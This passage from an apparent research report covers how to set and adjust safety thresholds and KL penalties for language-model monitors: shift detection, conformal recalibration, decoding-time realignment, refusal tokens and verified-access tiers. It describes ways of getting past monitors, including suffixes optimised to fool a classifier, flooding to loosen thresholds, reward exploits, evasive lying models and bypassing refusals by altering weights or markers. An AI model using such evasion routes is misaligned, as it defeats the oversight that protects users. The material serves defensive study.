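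Targets also depend on the length of answers. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 6 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.25 nats per token. Zhou's target of 0.15 nats per token is lower, but would add up to 1,500 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

There is little direct evidence on how well KL targets transfer between tasks. The 2017 robotics tests applied each setting to all seven tasks, and the best target beat the best fixed β by only 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, then went back to a fixed β for summaries. Zhou used the same gains in two phases of training but advises retuning them for models of other sizes.

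### Distance is not harm

A controller can hold the drift on target while the model gets worse, because an exploit and an equally rare improvement with the same score produce the same drift. Drift is therefore a poor measure of quality, as Ziegler and colleagues saw when their summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The copying kept most summaries accurate, but it may also have exploited labellers who used copying as a quick check for accuracy. People had to read the summaries to decide whether it was a fault.

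The controller also averages over the training prompts, whose mix may differ from real use. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 is about medicine, and the model has drifted 50 nats on those prompts and 6 on all others. The average is 6.04 nats, so a controller with a target of 6 would raise β by less than 0.1%. If the finished model goes to a service where a fifth of the questions are medical, its average drift there will be 14.8 nats, and β will no longer have any effect because training is over.

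Pixelis is an exception because it keeps training on new questions and its controller keeps running, but its drift is still a poor indicator of errors. Zhou tested a version that learns from a simple majority vote, first with normal votes and then with 30% of them flipped to imitate an attack. The error rate rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but the 95th percentile of the drift rose only from 0.29 to 0.31 nats per token.

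## Can alarm thresholds correct themselves after deployment?

A KL controller stops when training ends, but an operator can move an alarm threshold at any time, so a program could keep adjusting it while the service runs. The program would have to detect that conditions had changed and then find a threshold that suits the new ones. It can detect a change from the monitor's scores alone, but finding the right threshold usually requires information about which items were harmful, and operators have little of it.

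### Noticing a change in the scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of numbers by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Suppose 80% of a monitor's scores were below 0.1 during calibration, but only 55% of the latest 100 scores are. If the gap is no wider anywhere else, the KS statistic is 0.25. To watch a live service, the operator keeps the calibration scores as a fixed reference and recalculates the statistic as each new score replaces the oldest of the latest 100. The operator raises an alarm when the statistic passes a chosen level.

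For two samples of 100 with no shift between them, the textbook alarm threshold is about 0.19, which the statistic would exceed by chance 5% of the time. That rate applies to a single comparison, but a sliding window makes a new comparison with every item. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, therefore set the threshold by simulation, running 50 streams of harmless prompts through the detector, recording the highest statistic in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those 50 values. The resulting threshold is uncertain because it depends on the two or three most extreme streams.

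Leong tested the detector on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have 8 billion and 9 billion. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind. The table gives the average number of new prompts before the alarm, and the share of harmless 500-prompt streams that set off a false alarm.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts, reworded | Prompts in Singlish | Harmful text in a long wrapper | Public jailbreaks | Suffixes optimised to fool DeBERTa | False alarms |
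|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm, but 68 raised it before the change, and in 45 a matching stream with no change also raised one. Seven runs had both faults, which leaves 694 sound detections (86.8%). The false-alarm rates may be too low, because the calibration streams and the harmless test streams shared prompts. Even at these rates, a service with ten million prompts a day, or 20,000 stretches of 500, would have between 400 and 1,900 false alarms a day. To reduce them, it would need a much larger window or a higher level, and either would slow detection.

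The test was also easy in one way, because the traffic changed all at once from harmless to mostly harmful. The detector responds to any change, whether or not it matters. Leong's software cut every text at 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long-wrapper prompts the classifiers received only harmless wrapping, but the alarms still went off. When Leong mixed ordinary conversation, code and creative writing into DeBERTa's harmless traffic, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered them to 2.6%.

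*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring method that is meant to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Its example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis. If the patients become somewhat younger, the model stays accurate and no alarm is needed. If a new microbe hits children especially hard, the same symptoms lead to different outcomes and the model needs retraining. The method adjusts for mild changes in the inputs and places imaginary bets that something else has changed. If nothing else has, the chance that the bettor's money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%, so an alarm set at that point has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. But the method needs the true outcome of each case, which a hospital eventually learns and a chatbot operator usually doesn't.

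### What the scores cannot reveal

The KS detector is poor at detecting changes that affect a small part of the traffic. In Leong's simulations, about 20% of the traffic had to change before the detector caught 80% of cases. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, caught a 4% change after about 930 prompts. In one run on mixed harmless traffic, however, CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream. In another run it raised hardly more than usual, and Leong could not explain the difference.

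Most operators need to detect changes far smaller than even 4%. If harmful requests rise tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, no point on the cumulative distribution moves by more than 0.0009, which is too little for any workable alarm level to catch.

Successful attacks are even harder to detect, because a prompt that fools the monitor gets a low score and makes the traffic look normal. The detector that used only DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs with 22 suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. Comparing two classifiers works better. Of 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa passed, 37 produced a suspicious disagreement with Llama Guard and 46 with Text-Moderation. When Leong optimised prompts against two related classifiers at once, 11 of 20 passed both, although some had passed one of them before the attack.

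A monitor may also give no score. Leong asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate 100 prompts each, with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. The models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned 300 blank replies. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 299 valid scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

Intermediate token limits are more dangerous. Leong's fitted curve implies that at 80 tokens o3 would return a score for nearly every simple harmless prompt, but it returned one for only 13% of harmful prompts with attack suffixes. A developer who tested the limit on harmless prompts would think 80 tokens was plenty. Leong's program at first treated blanks as the highest danger score. A program that treated them as safe would let every such prompt through and add only a few low scores to the data the KS test checks. Counting blanks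 separately is a simple precaution.

### Recalibrating with conformal prediction

Once the operator knows that conditions have changed, they can look for a new threshold. Much of the research on finding one uses conformal prediction, which gives any classifier a guaranteed error rate. The classifier outputs a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set should contain the true answer, say, 95% of the time. A monitor lets an item through if its set contains only "harmless", blocks it if the set contains only "harmful", and sends it to a reviewer if the set contains both.

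The cut-off is set using labelled examples, say 99 of them. Each example gets a misfit score, which is high if the classifier gave the true label a low probability. The cut-off is the 95th smallest score, and the set for a new item includes every label whose misfit is no higher than that. If the new item comes from the same source as the examples, its true label's misfit is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so the set contains the true label 95% of the time.

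This guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes. One remedy is to use another classifier to estimate which calibration examples most resemble the new traffic, and give those more weight. Leong tried this in 12 combinations of classifier and traffic change, aiming for sets of labels that contain the true label 90% of the time. After the change, 11 combinations fell short of 90%, and reweighting brought only one of them back to that level. On reworded prompts, the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the true label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it to 19%.

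The reweighting had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers, because the extra classifier separated old items from new ones perfectly and so gave every calibration example the same minimum weight. Compressing the extra classifier's input to 32 dimensions raised Llama Guard from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma from 69% to 89.5% on the public jailbreaks. Leong did not measure the effect of compression for the other changes. The test also broke the method's assumptions, because every calibration example was harmless and every new item counted as harmful, and reweighting harmless examples cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones.

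### A threshold that moves after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid modelling the change. Their method checks each answer and adjusts α, the error level that determines the cut-off:

new α = α + γ · (target − err)

Here err is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, an error lowers α by 0.0095 and a correct result raises it by 0.0005, so nineteen correct results offset one error. A lower α gives larger sets and sends more items to reviewers. Six errors in quick succession would take α from 5% to below zero, at which point every set contains every label and every item goes to a reviewer.

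That extreme also makes the proof work. When α is below zero, the method can't make an error, so α can only rise. When α is above 1, every set is empty, so α can only fall. This keeps α bounded, so the steps up and down must nearly cancel over time, which happens only if about one answer in twenty is wrong. If α starts at 5%, the average error rate over T items is within 96/T of the target, or 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 items and about one point after 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every item.

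With a larger step, α adapts faster but swings more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility, and their method stayed near its target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed α did not.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. With 200 labelled items a week, the same proof allows an error rate of up to 56% in a single week. The average also doesn't protect small groups of users. If 2% of items come from people writing in one language, the monitor could be wrong about all of those items and still meet the 5% target if it were wrong about 3.1% of the rest.

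Rare catastrophes get the least protection because they barely affect the error rate. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, missing every harmful item adds only 0.01 percentage points. The operator could give harmful items a separate error target, but the program would then learn only from harmful items that somebody had found and labelled.

### Late and one-sided labels

Gibbs and Candès assume that the true label arrives after every item. Most later methods for adversarial data keep that assumption, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). These labels are generally unavailable in live monitoring of language models, so Schirmer and colleagues calibrated a single fixed threshold in advance.

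Late labels can delay a correction and then make it too large. Suppose labels arrive 1,000 items late and the error rate has doubled to 10%. The monitor handles 1,000 items at the wrong level before the first correction. The labels for those items then lower α by a total of 0.5, ten times its starting value, even if the problem has already passed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that the length of the delay matters less than whether the old labels are still informative about current items.

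The labels are also one-sided, because reviewers mostly see what the monitor has flagged. A program that learns only from flagged items will tend to loosen the threshold, as will a team that relies on complaints.

An operator without good labels might hold the number of alarms steady, since reviewers can handle only so many. In the earlier example, a service has 100 harmful exchanges among ten million a day, and the monitor catches 90 of them and raises about 10,090 alarms. If harmful exchanges rose to 10,000 a day, alarms would nearly double to 19,000 under a fixed threshold, and someone would notice. A program that kept alarms at 10,090 would have to raise the threshold until detection fell to about 80%, assuming scores that follow bell curves of equal width. The monitor would then miss about 2,000 harmful exchanges a day, twice as many as with the fixed threshold, and the alarm count would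 not show the change. Reviewers' verdicts would show it if someone tracked them, because about 80% of the alarms would be real instead of 1%.

### Labels from random audits

Random audits remove the one-sidedness because every item has a known chance of getting a label. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts Gibbs and Candès's rule by dividing each step by that chance. If the operator audits 1% of items and keeps γ at 0.01, a single audited error moves α by 0.95, which is far too large a step. Cutting γ to 0.0001 restores the original step for each label, but the program then needs about 100 times as many items to adapt.

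*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who can either let the monitor decide about an item or ask for its true label, but not both. The method requests labels at random and uses them to compare many candidate thresholds at once. The paper tests it with a small classifier that sorts prompts into 14 classes, one safe and 13 for different risks. The classifier correctly classified 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of adversarial rewrites.

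With labels for about 5% of the rewrites and 64 candidate thresholds, the method's sets contained the true class 72% of the time, with about three classes per set. The theoretical guarantee for so short a stream was only about 48%. Gibbs and Candès's method, which used every label, achieved the same accuracy with modestly smaller sets. This is encouraging for operators who can obtain few labels, although a set of three classes often leaves someone else to choose among them.

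The share of items that their theory recommends labeling shrinks as the stream gets longer. For ten million items it is about 0.46%, or 46,000 labels. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, only about five of those labels will belong to harmful items. The sample is large enough to estimate the false-alarm rate well, but with so few harmful items it is almost useless for estimating the detection rate.

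Pinterest estimates how much of its content violates policy by labeling a sample. It selects risky and popular content more often, then corrects for the unequal chances of selection, which gives more precise estimates from the same number of labels. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that the system has run daily for over a year. Risk scores affect only an item's chance of selection, so the estimates stay comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds. A measure like this would show a rise in harm even if the number of alarms stayed steady.

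A language model does the labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost of people, but its false positives matter a great deal when harm is rare. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the measured harm is false. Dobi and colleagues give a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where f is the labeller's false-positive rate and r is the share of violations it recognises. With f at 0.1% and r at 90%, a measured rate of 0.19% corresponds to a true rate of 0.1%. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the same labeller would produce about 11 false finds for every real one, and a small mistake in estimating f would swamp the answer.

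People can limit such mistakes by checking some of the labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many synthetic ones to detect when a deployed model's performance gets worse. On a question-answering task, its false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

### Attackers who respond

Users who want forbidden answers deliberately change the traffic that reaches a detector. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked as well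 as retraining with human labels for all the data.

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector recognised most new variants well enough to learn from them. But the detector labels a completely new kind of attack as harmless and then trains on that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second check, which attaches a suspected jailbreak to questions known to be harmful and tests whether the model answers. This check missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%) but found some new kinds that the retrained detector missed. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't design their prompts around the detector, and the guarantee from Skalse and colleagues doesn't cover attackers who watch what gets through and adjust.

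An attacker can also target the adjustment process. Someone could flood a service with harmless messages that look dangerous, wait for the program to raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, and then send a harmful request. The operator can guard against this by capping how far the threshold may rise in a day, or by letting the program lower it freely but requiring a person's approval to raise it. Under the second rule, however, the flood would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

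Limits of this kind also remove the long-run guarantee. Gibbs and Candès's proof depends on the program being able to send every item to a reviewer after a run of errors. A company that receives ten million requests a day and can review only 2,000 of them cannot allow this, so its error rate is no longer guaranteed to return to the target.

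## Can the choice be put off until the conditions are known?

A self-adjusting threshold depends on labels, most of which arrive late or never. A developer might therefore prefer to put off choosing a setting for as long as possible. Some methods make a model's restraint adjustable after training. AI companies also give verified users looser settings than the public gets, and they sometimes delay a release or limit it to a few partners.

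### Changing β without retraining

The KL coefficient looks like the hardest setting to postpone, because it acts throughout training. But Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to imitate a different β while a finished model is writing its answers. Their method, DeRa, needs only the reference model π₀ and one trained model π\*. In the optimal solution, the ratio π\*(x)/π₀(x) equals exp(r(x)/β) up to a constant, so the two models together already contain the reward. Raising the ratio to a power w has the same effect as dividing β by w:

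π_w(x) = π₀(x) · ( π\*(x) / π₀(x) )^w / Z_w

Z_w again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A weight of 0 gives the reference model and a weight of 1 gives the trained one. Training at β = 1 multiplied the exploit's odds by 148, which raised its share of answers from 1% to 60%. At w = 0.5 the multiplier is the square root of 148, about 12, and the exploit's share is 11%, as if the developer had trained at β = 2.

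Nobody can compute Z_w over every possible answer, so DeRa mixes the models one token at a time. Each model gives every candidate for the next token a raw score, called a logit, and the program uses

w · (trained model's logit) + (1 − w) · (reference model's logit)

Token-by-token mixing is only an approximation. For weights between 0 and 1, it leaves out a correction in the exact formula, which gives an opening less weight if the two models assign different probabilities to its continuations. The derivation also assumes that training reached its optimum, which doesn't happen in real runs.

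DeRa still worked well in the tests. Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then used DeRa to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also retrained the model at those values and had a larger model, PaLM 2, compare summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's results generally agreed with those of the retrained models, even at weights above 1. Its results suggested that 0.1 was too strong a penalty, and the retrained models' results confirmed this.

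An example with Zephyr-7b, an open chat model, shows the effect on safety. Asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at w = 0. At w = 1/6 it disapproved but still offered an overview, at w = 1 it advised against the idea, and at w = 10 its warnings began to lose coherence. In principle, DeRa could also make Cundy and Gleave's evasive models more honest, since mixing a model trained at β = 0.1 with its reference at w = 0.2 corresponds to β = 0.5, where lies were much rarer. This would need testing, because those models may have been far from the optimum.

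Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Averaging the models' parameters avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it gave worse results. They suggest using DeRa to find a promising β and then retraining only at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the mixed distribution, which avoids running two models but means the weight can no longer be changed. To allow adjustment during use, it adds a layer that at first changes nothing, then trains only that layer.

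The developer still needs a way to choose the weight. In the Reddit test, PaLM 2 judged the summaries. A developer without a trustworthy judge could change the weight but couldn't evaluate the result.

### A dial for refusals

When a model learns to refuse during training, the mix of training examples determines which requests it refuses, and changing that normally means training again. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) makes it adjustable after training. In the training data, every refusal starts with one marker and every ordinary answer starts with another. The trained model therefore predicts a marker before it writes anything else, and the probability of the refusal marker works like a monitor's score. The operator picks a threshold, and the model begins with the refusal marker whenever the probability is above it.

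The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 harmless look-alikes from CoCoNot, a dataset covering five kinds of request that a model should decline, only one of which concerns safety. In one version, each kind had its own marker, so an operator could adjust how often the model refused one kind without much effect on the others. The table gives the share of requests the models refused.

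| Markers and threshold | Requests that treat the model as a person | Questions with no definite answer | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker, no threshold | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| One marker, threshold of 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |
| Five markers, no threshold | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Five markers, threshold of 0.1 for these two kinds | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |

With separate markers, the model refused more of the requests it should have refused, with almost no increase in wrong refusals. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same questions they tested on. The experiment also provides little evidence about dangerous requests, since the model already refused 99% of the safety questions without any threshold.

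The reply does not always match the marker either. Of 323 replies that began with the marker for an ordinary answer, 46 were refusals. In a test on questions about dates, the rate of wrongful refusals did not fall below about 35% at any threshold, because the model had also learned to refuse from ordinary training data that had no markers. The probabilities were also poorly calibrated. The refusal rate they implied differed from the real one by 27 percentage points on average, or 23 after a simple correction, so an operator who wants a particular refusal rate has to measure it.

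### Policies that a monitor reads as it works

A guard model can also take its rules as text. The operator writes a policy describing what to allow and what to block, and the guard reads it along with each item. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard with downloadable weights released in October 2025, works this way. With the same guard, a hospital could permit questions about lethal doses and a school could forbid them.

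Fable 5's biology classifier, by contrast, learns its rules only through training, so loosening them took Anthropic several weeks. A guard that reads its policy during use would not have needed new training data or retraining. Anthropic would still have had to consult experts and check the results, because nobody can tell from a rule's wording how many harmless requests it will block.

Guards of this kind often reason before they decide, and the reasoning guard discussed earlier gave scores of almost exactly zero or one. An operator may therefore find the policy easy to rewrite but the threshold nearly useless for small adjustments.

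### Who may turn the dial

Every adjustable setting needs a default, which the developer has to choose under the same uncertainty as before. Many users will never change it. Those most eager to change it include people like the would-be credit card forger, who would set w to zero. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about their markers. They note that a user who could insert the marker for an ordinary answer could get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, so customers of an online service should not have access to that marker.

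A company can enforce such a rule only on its own computers. Once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy and change the threshold or leave out the monitor. Liu and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B published both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, and DeRa needs both. They present this as a benefit because people can tailor a model to their needs. Publishing the weights also means the maker can't tighten the copies people already have, even if it later publishes a stricter version.

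### Different settings for verified users

For models that stay on a company's computers, the question becomes whom to trust with a looser setting. Professionals and the public differ in their base rates of harm, so a single threshold is a compromise between them. Suppose a service receives a million cybersecurity requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Professionals send 900,000 of the requests but only nine of the harmful ones. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier cost table, the best thresholds give these results:

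| Group | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with one threshold | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| Professionals, with their own threshold | 0.33% | 0.4 |
| Everyone else, with their own threshold | 4.6% | 0.3 |

Separate thresholds roughly halve both the false blocks and the misses. Professionals benefit, but people outside the programme, such as students and hobbyists who can't prove a profession, face more than three times as many blocks as before, because harmful requests are now a larger share of their group's traffic. The real gain is probably smaller than in the table, since professionals' harmless work looks more like an attack than other people's does.

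Anthropic's programme for security work follows this logic. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, but qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. The tiers cover Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models. According to an applicant's account on bubbles.town, Mythos 5.1 is the public Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Verified customers still face the new blocks on research into breaking encryption.

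Access for biologists came more slowly. In late August 2026, Anthropic still limited them to Opus-class models by default, but it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government for work with Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

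OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. Individuals verify who they are, companies request access for a team, and customers who further authenticate themselves as defenders can apply for higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. A company's answers and attestations on the application form become part of its contract, so a false statement has legal as well as technical consequences. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reported in April that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The top tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with further training for defensive work and fewer restrictions. OpenAI changed the model itself for these users, whereas Mythos 5.1 differs from Fable 5.1 only in its safeguards.

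Little evidence exists on how well these programmes work. The public figures are mostly counts of participants. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government evaluators in the United States and Britain to test its capabilities and safeguards, but tests of a model don't show how its verified users behave. To judge the programmes, outsiders would need to know how often verified users are still blocked and how many the companies have caught misusing their access.

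The second number matters because verified users can have bad intentions and attackers can steal accounts. Suppose attackers control one professional account in 10,000 in the example above, and use it as heavily as its owner would. Professionals' accounts would then send 90 harmful requests a day instead of nine. The two thresholds together would miss 4.7 harmful requests a day, compared with 2.6 for the single threshold. Even a very small share of accounts controlled by attackers can therefore make the looser setting worse than having no programme, unless the company audits verified accounts closely enough to find them.

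### Holding back a release

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, indicates that the six-week delay was part of a separate decision about training the next model, although Johnson's article attaches it to the release.

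In August Anthropic had defended the opposite choice for Fable 5, arguing that waiting would have delayed users' access by weeks or months. The two decisions can both be right. A company can improve a classifier while the model is in use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so the prospect of a better classifier is not in itself a reason to wait. Waiting is better only if the model would do more harm than good in the meantime, even at the best setting available. In June a crude setting looked acceptable, because it is much easier to recognise that a question is about biology than that it is dangerous, and most customers don't need biology. In cybersecurity the same approach would block a great deal of ordinary programming. Each miss by a classifier also does more harm when the model is more capable. Amodei did not say in the quoted statement which classifiers fell short or what standard they have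 to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether these differences explain the change, or when the pause should end.

Delay also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, since customers may move to a rival with weaker safeguards. Amodei (2026) hopes, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that responsible practices will spread because job candidates and customers reward the companies that adopt them. Such pressure could make a pause less damaging for the next company, but it would not help Anthropic find the right threshold.

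### What a pilot can teach

Delaying release gives a developer time to build a better monitor, but the developer can't measure deployment conditions without some deployment, because it learns nothing about a model's public users while only the company can use it. A staged release is meant to allow both preparation and measurement. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI release some models to selected partners first. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the US government access to new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

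Selected partners are useful for finding false alarms, since they do demanding, legitimate work and will complain when a monitor interrupts it. They are a poor guide to misuse, because the company chose them for their trustworthiness. If partners send a million requests and none is harmful, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that their rate of harmful requests is below three in a million, but that limit doesn't apply to the public.

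Opening the model to a random 1% of the public would fix the selection problem, but the company would still be slow to learn how many harmful requests its monitor misses. Suppose the service will eventually receive ten million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful. A two-week pilot would handle 1.4 million requests, 140 of them harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful requests would catch 126 and miss 14. The company could measure the false-alarm rate within a day. But if its staff read 3,000 randomly chosen requests that the monitor had not flagged, they would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of the 14.

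Privacy arrangements can make the search harder still. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so Anthropic can't look back for misuse spread over many requests. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 Anthropic began publicly testing a system that flags such misuse while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

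Even a perfectly measured pilot would only cover users who were new to the safeguards. Jailbreaks improve as people try and share them, so the detection rate in the first two weeks is likely to be higher than the rate a few months after everyone has access.

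## Is there a setting that is acceptable under every condition?

A pilot narrows the range of possible deployment conditions but seldom leaves only one. A developer who must choose a setting anyway can look for one that does tolerably well under all the remaining conditions. Whether such a setting exists depends partly on what counts as tolerable, and the usual definitions lead to different answers even in a small example.

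### Three settings, two sets of conditions

Suppose a developer can choose a loose, middle or strict setting, and conditions will turn out either benign, with few attackers, or hostile, with many. Each loss below combines the harm from misses and false alarms. A setting's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss possible in the same conditions.

| Setting | Loss if benign | Loss if hostile | Regret if benign | Regret if hostile |
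|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Middle | 5 | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| Strict | 20 | 10 | 19 | 0 |

Minimax regret means choosing the setting with the smallest maximum regret. Here that is the strict setting, with a maximum regret of 19, compared with 20 for the middle setting and 90 for the loose one.

Minimising expected loss requires a probability p that conditions are hostile. The expected losses are 1 + 99p for loose, 5 + 25p for middle and 20 − 10p for strict. Loose is therefore best when p is below about 5%, middle when p is between about 5% and 43%, and strict when p is higher. A developer who put p at 20% would choose middle, with an expected loss of 10, compared with 18 for strict.

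Minimax regret needs no probability, which helps when nobody knows p, but it is sensitive to the losses. If strict's loss in benign conditions were 25 instead of 20, its regret would be 24 and middle would have the lowest worst-case regret. That loss is mostly harm to legitimate users who go without help, and such harm is hard to estimate to within a quarter. A developer who minimised the worst loss instead of the worst regret would still choose strict, since 25 is less than 30.

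The rule's choice also depends on options that nobody would pick. If the strict setting has a benign loss of 24, its regret is 23 and the rule selects the middle setting. If the developer drops the loose setting from the list, the lowest benign loss becomes 5, the strict setting's regret falls to 19, and the rule selects the strict setting.

Mixing settings can work better than using any one of the three alone. If the developer assigns the middle setting to a random 54% of sessions and the strict setting to the rest, the average regret is about 10.9 in either kind of conditions. This would not work if an attacker could keep opening new sessions until one had the middle setting.

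### A penalty on rare answers

During training, the unknown condition that matters most is where the proxy reward is wrong. One way to guard against many possible errors at once is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 2.09 nats and a χ² of about 35. If the answer started at one in a million, the KL divergence is 7.6 nats and χ² is about 360,000. A χ² penalty would also catch the policies that exploit heavy-tailed reward errors while barely increasing KL divergence.

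χ² is a natural measure here because it limits how far a reward model's errors can grow. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the average error on the trained model's answers is at most √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on its own training data. If the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.6 at a χ² of 35. At 360,000 it is 60, which rules out nothing. Their χ² also covers the difference between the prompts in the preference data and those in deployment, which no penalty on the model's answers can reduce.

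Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built this idea into a method called χPO. It maximises the average reward minus

β · ( ½ χ²(π‖π₀) + KL(π‖π₀) )

In practice, χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀). Solving for the best policy in the earlier example, where an exploit scores 5 and the reference model produces it 1% of the time, shows how much difference this makes.

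| β | Exploit's share with a KL penalty | Exploit's share with the χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 11% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 8.7% |

Under the χPO penalty, the sudden jump between β = 2 and β = 0.5 disappears. On the second question in the earlier example, the reference model gives a real improvement, worth 3 points, 20% of the time. χPO at β = 0.5 raises that share to 76%, while a KL penalty weak enough to do the same would let the exploit reach 41%. But χPO relies even more heavily than KL on good answers being common in the reference model. If the rare answer scoring 5 is a valid proof rather than an exploit, χPO suppresses it just as strongly, and β would have to fall to about 0.08 before the proof made up 60% of answers.

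The guarantee for χPO limits how far its model's true reward can fall below that of any other model the developer might have wanted. The shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of human comparisons and C is 1 plus the other model's χ² divergence from the reference. If the other model always gives an answer that the reference gives 1% of the time, C is 100, and matching it takes about 100 times as much data as matching the reference. The proof assumes that preferences follow the standard exponential formula, that rewards are bounded, and that the network can represent the best penalised policy. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/ln n, whatever its β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. In that case, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 would halve DPO's shortfall and cut χPO's to a tenth.

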